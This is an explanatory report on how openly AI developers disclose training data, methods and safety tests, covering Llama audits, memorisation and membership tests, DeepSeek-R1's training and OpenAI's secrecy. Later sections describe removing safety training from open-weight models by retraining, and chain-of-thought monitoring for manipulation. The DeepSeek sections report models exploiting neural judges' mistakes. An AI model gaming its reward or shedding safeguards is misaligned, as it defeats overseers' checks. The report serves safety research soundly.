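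The model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, describes the training data as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from Meta's products. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the passage, which mentions public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant. Meta thus disclosed that it had reversed its announced exclusion of such data from Llama 2. But Meta uses almost the same words on a general web page about all its AI work, so the passage gives little information specific to Llama 4. The OSAI Index, the European database for which Blankvoort wrote his guide, quotes the passage in its Llama 4 entry as the description of the base model's data.

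Meta continued to publish how much training data it used. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, on 40 trillion tokens and the larger one, Maverick, on 22 trillion. The article also reports that Meta discarded the half of its training examples that earlier Llama models predicted most easily.

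### An audit of 41 releases

*What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) examined whether other developers had also become less open about pretraining. It applied 24 indicators from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index to 41 releases from 17 model families. Fifteen indicators concern data, and the other nine cover computing power, training methods, the models a release is derived from, and train-test overlap. A later release gets credit for information in an earlier report only if the developer states that the information still applies.

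ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and both researchers checked every decision. The second researcher could see the first one's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent scorers would be.

Llama 1 scored 10, Llama 2 scored 6 and Llama 3.1 scored 8. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, Meta lost seven points: two for how it acquired its data and which public datasets it used, three for data processing, and two for the duration and hardware of training. It gained three points, for the mix of languages, the owner of the computers and the use of customer data. It presumably earned the customer data point by stating that it used none. With Llama 3.1, Meta regained the points for data processing and hardware but lost those for languages and customer data.

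Llama's total score rose from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, but its data acquisition score fell to zero. Llama 1 is still the only one of the 27 open-weight releases in the audit to earn the point for naming its main public datasets.

The audit is strict, and Llama 3.1 got no point for disclosing the subjects its data covers because Islam and Zaman judged Meta's four categories too broad. It also got none for computing power, because Meta published a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations without explaining how it measured or estimated it. A lost point does not mean that Meta withdrew a document or deliberately hid information. Llama 4 is not in the sample, which was normally limited to models with a technical report or research paper. The broader index includes Llama 4, and Wan and colleagues found that Meta fell from first to last among the six companies scored in all three editions.

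DeepSeek's scores declined more steadily. Its first three releases in the audit scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. DeepSeek-V3 lost the points for the methods and purposes of data processing but gained one for hardware. V3.2 lost the hardware point, and V4-Flash, the latest release in the sample, lost the point for stating which models, if any, it was derived from.

Across all the families, Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven, so an early report is an unreliable guide to a later model of the same name. The audit does not show a uniform decline, because some families improved and the pairs include side branches as well as direct successors.

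The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, while the 14 that Islam and Zaman classed as open source or reproducible averaged 16.07. OLMo 3, one of those 14, scored 17. They caution that the gap is partly a result of how they grouped the releases, since they used access to training code and data both to sort the releases and to score them.

Their tables allow a rough estimate of this effect. The indicators for training code and for data that others could reassemble account for two points of the almost 11-point gap, because all 14 open-source releases met both and no open-weight release met either. Another 3.7 points come from four indicators on customer data and licensed data. A developer can earn these by stating that it used no such data, which is easier for one that trained only on public datasets. The remaining gap of about five points is still large. Almost two of those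 points concern data processing, which any developer could describe without releasing a dataset.

### Why the weights do not reveal the data

Three features of training prevent even an expert from working backwards from a model's weights to the data used to produce them.

Llama's weights are far smaller than the text used to train them. The Llama 1 dataset took up about 4.7 terabytes, while the weights of the largest Llama 1 model fill about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The difference is greater for later models. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) cites a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens that occupies 44 terabytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about that many tokens, and the 70-billion-weight version fills about 140 gigabytes, some 300 times less. No compression method can shrink ordinary text that much and still restore it word for word, so the weights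 cannot contain most of the text in full.

Training also mixes the contributions of different texts. Meta processed about four million tokens of Llama 1's data at a time, calculated one combined adjustment to the weights, and repeated this some 350,000 times for the largest model. Each adjustment changed weights that earlier text had already shaped, so a weight's final value does not reveal the individual adjustments that produced it.

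Researchers cannot recover a unique training dataset from a model's weights, because many different datasets could produce similar weights. For example, thousands of web pages state that Paris is the capital of France, and a model would learn this just as well if the developer left out or paraphrased one of them.

Outsiders can still learn something about the training data by testing whether a particular text was in it, looking for passages the model memorised, or studying the program that divides text into tokens.

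### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A membership inference test estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on. But a model also predicts simple or conventional text well, even when that text wasn't in its training data.

Stronger tests correct for this by training many comparison models similar to the target, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the target resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale than anyone before them. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion weights on subsets of C4, and used 128 comparison models for each main test.

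The researchers measured the test's success by the chance that it scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the best result was 0.699, and the result for the largest model was 0.553. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently identified as part of one model's training data, 287 were not in it.

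The test was more accurate when the training data was repeated, and after ten passes the result for one model rose to 0.797. Meta's model was trained on Wikipedia and the books about twice, so these may be easier to detect than web pages used only once. The experiments do not establish how well the test would work on a model hundreds of times larger than those tested. With a fixed amount of data, the test worked better on larger models, but there was no steady trend when the data grew with the model.

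Unlike most outsiders, Hayes and colleagues also knew the target model's architecture and training setup, and could draw their comparison data from the same collection as its training data. Someone testing Llama 4 lacks this information about the data, and could not afford to train 128 similar models anyway. Tests that need less computing have reported better results, around 0.8, but often by comparing old texts with texts written after the model's training, in which case they may only be detecting the age of the text.

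Even an accurate test of whether a model was trained on a writer's text might not prove anything to a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that a writer who relies on such a test must show that it rarely gives false positives. This would require running the test on versions of the same model trained without the writer's text, and no such versions exist.

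They do accept some other evidence, including "canaries", which are texts that an owner plants in a work before publishing it. Suppose the owner plants one string picked at random from 1,000. If the model had not been trained on the work, it would rank that string as the most familiar of the 1,000 only one time in 1,000. This is convincing evidence, but only owners who planted a string before the developer collected the data can use it. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks in the training data and the recovery of memorised text.

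### Recovering memorised books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for memorised text in 14 models. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that was among Llama 1's named sources. Every ten characters through each book, they gave the model a 50-token passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens.

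This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If a model gives each correct token a 90% chance, its chance of reproducing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give the correct tokens an average chance of about 87%.

The results varied greatly by book. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those with a probability of at least 1% covered 91%. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. It had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, however, less than 2% of the text was recoverable.

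Cooper and colleagues tested the method on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training, to check that it did not mistake lucky guesses for memory. They recovered only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In one of the books, it could reproduce only a few famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. These controls make it very unlikely that chance explains the long passages from *Harry Potter*.

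A recovered passage is therefore strong evidence that the training data contained that text, but not that it contained a particular file. Popular books have many copies and excerpts online, and the model may have learned from those. Cooper and colleagues also found memorised passages in models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google. They concluded that these models had been trained on at least parts of the books, though not necessarily on Books3.

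Failure to recover a text is much weaker evidence that a model was not trained on it. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, is in Books3, but the researchers recovered less than 0.4% of it from any model. Hayes and colleagues also found that texts their membership test correctly identified as training data could not be recovered in practice, since even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts. A tester must also already have the text, so the method can check a suspicion about a particular book but cannot list unknown sources.

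Open weights help with this work. Cooper and colleagues could calculate exact probabilities on their own machines, in thousands of experiments that used 394 days of chip time. A user of a closed model usually sees only its answers, and the developer may block attempts to reproduce books.

### Estimating proportions from the tokenizer

A small separate program, the tokenizer, divides text into the tokens that a model reads. Developers train the tokenizer on a sample of text. They start with single bytes, merge the pair that most often occurs together into a new token, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. Anyone with the tokenizer can read the merges in order.

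Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that this order contains information about the sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in code but rare in prose. At every step, the merged pair must have been at least as frequent as every other pair in the whole sample. If αᵢ is the unknown share of category i (such as English or Python), and cᵢ(p) is the frequency of pair p in that category, then the merged pair m must satisfy

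Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every other pair p.

The researchers measured the frequencies in their own sample texts, then used a computer to search for the shares that best satisfied all these conditions. In tests on tokenizers with known data, the typical error was about one percentage point for categories such as books and code, and far less for languages.

The method accurately estimates the data used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. It estimated that 48% of the Llama 3 tokenizer's data was non-English text, whereas Meta reports that only 8% of the model's training data was multilingual. Both figures can be correct, because Meta took most of the tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and added merges mainly to handle other languages, and the estimate covers only these additions. The method cannot detect Llama 2's "new mix" of data, because Meta reused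 the Llama 1 tokenizer. It also cannot identify a specific source within a category, such as a single publisher.

### The same weights with different scores

Weights do not show how a developer obtained its test scores either. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives two scores for the smallest Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The model scored 69.4 when given five sample questions with answers first, and 73.0 when given none but reasoning step by step. Meta stated the method behind each score. For Llama 2, Meta ran the tests with an internal software library. For two competing models, MPT and Falcon, it used the better of its own result and any published one.

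The training data affects scores too. In an experiment, Meta added practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks near the end of pretraining. This raised the smallest model's scores on those benchmarks by 24.0% and 6.4%, but made almost no difference to the largest model's. Meta reports that it left such questions out of this stage of training for the released models. Outsiders cannot confirm this by inspecting the weights, so they must either trust Meta or look for signs that the models memorised the questions.

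Meta also checked Llama 3.1's training data for overlap with the main benchmarks by searching for shared sequences of eight tokens. This check is useful, but Islam and Zaman gave it no point because Meta did not report the overlap for every test. None of the 41 releases in their audit met that requirement.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for its Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site calculates ratings from these votes. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their matchups, so small differences in style can affect the order of closely matched models.

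The rating was for an "experimental chat" version of Maverick, not the version people could download. Meta's announcement included this label, but many readers assumed the rating applied to the released model, which ranked far lower when LMArena later tested it.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. It changed its rules and published a sample of the contests so people could read the answers. Meta replied that it routinely experimented with customised versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed complaints about the model's quality to hosting services that were still adjusting their software.

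The open weights helped expose the difference, since anyone could run the released model and compare its answers with those on LMArena. But nobody outside Meta could repeat the advertised result, because Meta had not released the weights of the experimental version. Meta's denial about test questions was equally hard to check without the training data.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, raised a broader objection. LMArena let developers test unreleased models under code names such as "goose" and "deep-inertia". Using data collected from the site, the researchers identified 43 such models from Meta (27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard) and two from Nvidia.

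Private testing matters because ratings contain chance error. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and the error in each rating is typically about 10 points. The best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high on average, and publishing only that rating will make the developer's model look better than it is. Meta's versions probably differed in quality, and choosing the best one is a normal part of development. The number of versions therefore shows that Meta had an opportunity to benefit from luck, but not how much it benefited.

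LMArena disputed parts of the study, arguing that every developer could submit models for private testing and that the system was not unfair because one developer chose to submit more. Equal access would not remove the statistical problem. Readers of a rating would still need to know how many versions the developer had tried, and they cannot learn this from the released weights.

### Access under Meta's terms

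Llama's weights are free to download, but the licence is more restrictive than ordinary open source licences. Companies with 700 million or more monthly users need Meta's permission for commercial use, and everyone must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. On the scale from the first section, this is partial model openness.

Meta can also stop distributing a model. In its developer FAQ, Meta explains why Llama 3.1 70B is no longer among its downloads and recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a replacement. People who already have the older weights can keep running them, and other companies also host Llama models. But the two models have different weights, so a researcher who wants to repeat the *Harry Potter* experiment exactly must find a copy of the older model elsewhere.

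## DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI: training methods published and withheld

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and published the model's weights and a paper on its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature in September 2025.

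### o1: test scores without a method

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to o1's training with a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm". In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the practice problems. It published a graph in which accuracy rises with training compute, but gave no figures for the compute. On the scale from the first section, this is a launch announcement without an account of training.

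OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. It hoped to monitor the raw text for warning signs, such as an intention to manipulate the user. Monitoring required the model to reason freely, so OpenAI did not train the chain of thought to follow its content policies, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the text. The software developer Simon Willison objected to the decision in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, where he took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning.

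The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI left the reasoning untrained, but it is a weak reason to hide the text from outside researchers, who could have looked for the same warning signs. DeepSeek's experiments support the competitive argument, because they show that a rival can save a lot of work by copying a strong model's reasoning. A 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba scored 72.6% on the AIME after DeepSeek trained it on examples generated with R1. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

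### R1-Zero and checkable answers

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. This training used no human examples of good reasoning.

The rewards came from simple rules. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model received a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. It also avoided using a second neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

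To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result for answer *i* is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the model gives four answers to a question and only the first is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

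| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been correct, no answer would have had an advantage, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Two other terms in the training formula limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from an earlier copy of itself.

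GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. The older method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is difficult when later steps in a long chain of thought may revise earlier ones. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing power.

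R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating 16 answers to each question. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek highlights an "aha moment" late in training, when the model began to use the word "wait" far more often as it reconsidered its work. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself. But the increase came after step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, so the extra room may partly explain it. Readers can consider this because DeepSeek published the setting.

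### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages and published test scores for each. The table shows scores from two of the tests, the AIME and AlpacaEval 2.0. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another AI model compares answers to everyday requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
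|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

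About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning problems. DeepSeek had an earlier version of the model answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.

The last stage needed neural networks as judges, because no simple rule can score an essay. DeepSeek shows that when it relied on the helpfulness judge for too long, the judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming. It therefore used these judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

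DeepSeek also described methods that had failed. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but found steps hard to define and harder to check. It tried a search method from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. Reinforcement learning also did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of its smaller models, which had 7 and 16 billion weights. Companies seldom publish such results, though doing so can save other researchers months of work.

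### What peer review added

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down its descriptions of the model as humanlike and added details about data and safety. In Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which allowed others to verify and improve its algorithms.

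In the new material, DeepSeek reported using 147,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero and R1 and to create the fine-tuning data. It put the cost at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. This widely quoted figure excludes the base model, which Scientific American says cost about $6 million, and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

The expanded paper also has a long safety report. DeepSeek's own chat service has a filter that flags risky conversations with a list of keywords, then uses another model, DeepSeek-V3, to decide whether to retract the answer. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on public benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of its own.

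| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | o1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (higher is safer) | 35.0% | 89.3% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's questions (lower is safer) | 25.2% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 22.0% | 10.7% |

People who download R1 get the model without the filter, so the first column applies to them. DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 often fulfilled. Copyright can't explain the result of DeepSeek's own test, in which R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal activity, about twice Claude's rate. DeepSeek rates the unfiltered model's safety as moderate and advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to add a similar filter. It published the full instructions it gives to DeepSeek-V3, which makes this advice easier to follow.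 *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of the Nature paper, still considered the safety evaluations limited and called for independent audits and mandatory documentation of training data.

DeepSeek reports that, to limit contamination, it removed any training text that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or its solution. This eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter misses paraphrased questions. It also argues that the base model's data ends in July 2024, before some of the tests existed, but the 2024 AIME took place early that year, before the cutoff. DeepSeek also used the AIME as its main guide in choosing which models to develop. Scores on a test that guided development tend to be somewhat inflated, though DeepSeek doesn't specify which years' exams it used.

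The referees also asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, as press reports had suggested. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them deliberately. As further evidence, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to an Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

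This experiment shows that the method can work without examples from o1, but it does not show what DeepSeek trained R1 on. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the reply as convincing as a published reply could be. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's examples. Direct copying is also less likely because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users.

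### What DeepSeek kept private

DeepSeek published the code to run R1 but not the code that trained it. It describes the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data as web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, without naming a site or a publisher. In an appendix, DeepSeek writes that it is releasing the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the text has "xxx" in place of a web address. DeepSeek gave the journal this data as an attachment during review. Scientific American reported that the company had not published its training data as part of the paper.

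Readers therefore have to rely on DeepSeek's summaries, which leave gaps. R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, which DeepSeek equates to 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the paper's table of reinforcement learning data lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. The table may describe the set used for R1 instead, but nobody can confirm this without the data.

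Researchers who wanted to reproduce R1 had to build the missing parts. Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 within days of the release. Its engineers wrote training code and published a dataset of 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions generated by R1. R1's open weights let them generate these solutions, but training a model on them only imitates R1 and does not test whether DeepSeek's method works from scratch.

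A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tested DeepSeek's method, GRPO, on the same 32-billion-weight Alibaba model with which DeepSeek had reached 47% on the AIME. Their first attempt reached 30%. After several changes they reached 50%, and in March 2025 they published the improved method, DAPO, with its code and data. One change was to discard questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from them. Another was to raise the upper limit on how much more likely a single update can make an answer. DeepSeek's January paper had omitted its own value for this limit, which other teams need to apply the method. The expanded paper gives the value as 10, while 0.2 is common, and DeepSeek calls the setting crucial.

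DeepSeek's later reports also describe methods more fully than data. Its December 2025 report on V3.2 explains a way for the model to process long texts with less computation, changes to GRPO, and a system for generating practice tasks. DeepSeek's falling score in Islam and Zaman's audit, which mostly concerned data, is consistent with this.

### OpenAI from GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI once described its models in about as much detail as DeepSeek does. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), its architecture, the compute used in training and the proportions of its data. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mixture, and pages linked from Reddit made up another 22%. The researchers also reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much. However, they did not identify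 the contents of two collections of books, and OpenAI kept the weights private.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 describes a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. The report includes a graph of how well GPT-4 and smaller models predicted OpenAI's own code, plotted against training compute, but it gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

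Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. He said competition was at that time a more important reason than safety for withholding research, but he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

### The record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers usually guard such measurements as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a more recent model 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct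 next token a probability of about 37% on average (the geometric mean), and the more recent model about 47%. Pachocki reports that the more recent model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

The loss began to fall much more steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's contribution to its own development.

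In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, which the loss does not capture. OpenAI has published very little about its post-training and reasoning methods.

Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements because the test text is OpenAI's private code. Comparisons over time are also uncertain because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make, and Thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this.

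Other companies' models raise the same problem. HeadTopics' news report *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* gives a loss of 0.819 for a Microsoft model on the same test data. But Microsoft's AI chief cautioned that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki acknowledges that the record gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He published it because he wants developers to agree on a level of loss that none will go below until they can better understand and monitor their models. Such an agreement would need a common measure of progress but would not require developers to share their methods. The record contains no architecture, model size, compute figure or list of data.

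### Competition and safety as reasons for secrecy

Google DeepMind has also become more cautious about publishing. The Financial Times, which interviewed current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its internal review and could hold back strategically important generative AI papers for six months. Google researchers had published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to advancing research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

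A six-month delay harms science much less than permanent secrecy, and in a fast-moving field it may protect most of a method's commercial value. The safety argument for secrecy is harder to assess. A published method can help careless or malicious developers build powerful models, and DeepSeek warns that users can fine-tune R1 to remove its safety training. But Tunstall told Scientific American that outsiders will find it very hard to judge whether developers' models pose risks unless the developers share much of their process.

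Publication also spreads good methods quickly. Sun estimated in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Publication also let other researchers correct the method. A group led by Zichen Liu showed in 2025 that dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and proposed removing that step. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 prevented this kind of scrutiny, but protected the general approach from competitors for only about four months, until DeepSeek published a method that produced similar scores.

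## Open-weight models and the safety tests published with them

People who download DeepSeek-R1 can run it without DeepSeek's filter and retrain it to answer requests that DeepSeek taught it to refuse. A safety score for the released version of an open-weight model therefore covers only one of the many versions that people will use.

### RAND's review of 37 model families

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers test open-weight models, covering 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published it on 4 May 2026. The researchers found that existing test practices, which mostly suit closed models, miss risks that arise when the weights are public. They propose "proportional evaluation", with tests that match those risks, and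 use four criteria for it, numbered PE1 to PE4.

Only one of the 37 families met all four criteria, and most met none. A review of this kind depends on what developers report, so it can miss tests that a company ran but never described. Customers cannot rely on those tests, though, because they don't know about them.

The one family is probably gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it the only frontier open-weight model known to have come with results from harmful retraining done before release. The technical reports for most comparable models contain no tests of deliberate alteration. Stephen Casper worked on both this paper and the RAND review, so the two are not fully independent.

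### Why open weights need different tests

A company that serves a closed model can monitor it for abuse, block accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these controls still work once the weights are public, and finds that very few do. The framework, published in November 2026, is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases the open-weight GLM models.

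Safety training adjusts a model's weights, and further training can reverse the adjustment. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to do this. Other researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but some of the best methods failed after retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even retraining for a harmless purpose, such as adapting a model to a company's own documents, may weaken the model's refusals without the company noticing.

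The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers can delete the code that blocks harmful uses, or study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

Few people have the skill and computing power to retrain the largest models, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy for anyone to download. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article from September 2025, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without the original refusals had already appeared. OpenAI cannot recall them. If a developer finds a flaw in an open-weight model, it can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it.

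An ordinary safety test puts harmful requests to the released model and counts how often it complies. In a tampering test, the testers first alter the model, such as by retraining it, then measure how capable it has become in a dangerous field. Tse and colleagues regard ordinary tests as a lower bound on the worst behaviour a model could show, and tampering tests as a necessary step before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires malicious retraining.

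The framework cites the RAND review but has its own list of tests. Under the framework, auditors should also have full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, and developers should estimate marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. A model that offers only capabilities readily available elsewhere adds little risk.

A tampering test shows how far one team got with its own data, time and budget, and a better team might get further. Tse and colleagues therefore overstate what these tests show when they write that the tests give a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried as well as what score the altered model reached.

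### gpt-oss and the estimate of worst-case misuse

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two text-only reasoning models, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with a separate usage policy. Users can read the models' full chain of thought, unlike o1's, which OpenAI hid. OpenAI did not release the training data.

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, explains that earlier safety evaluations had studied models as released, whereas a determined attacker would retrain them. For their main experiment, the researchers therefore did what such an attacker would do and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These are two of the three areas of severe risk that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework,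 the policy it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The third is AI that improves itself.

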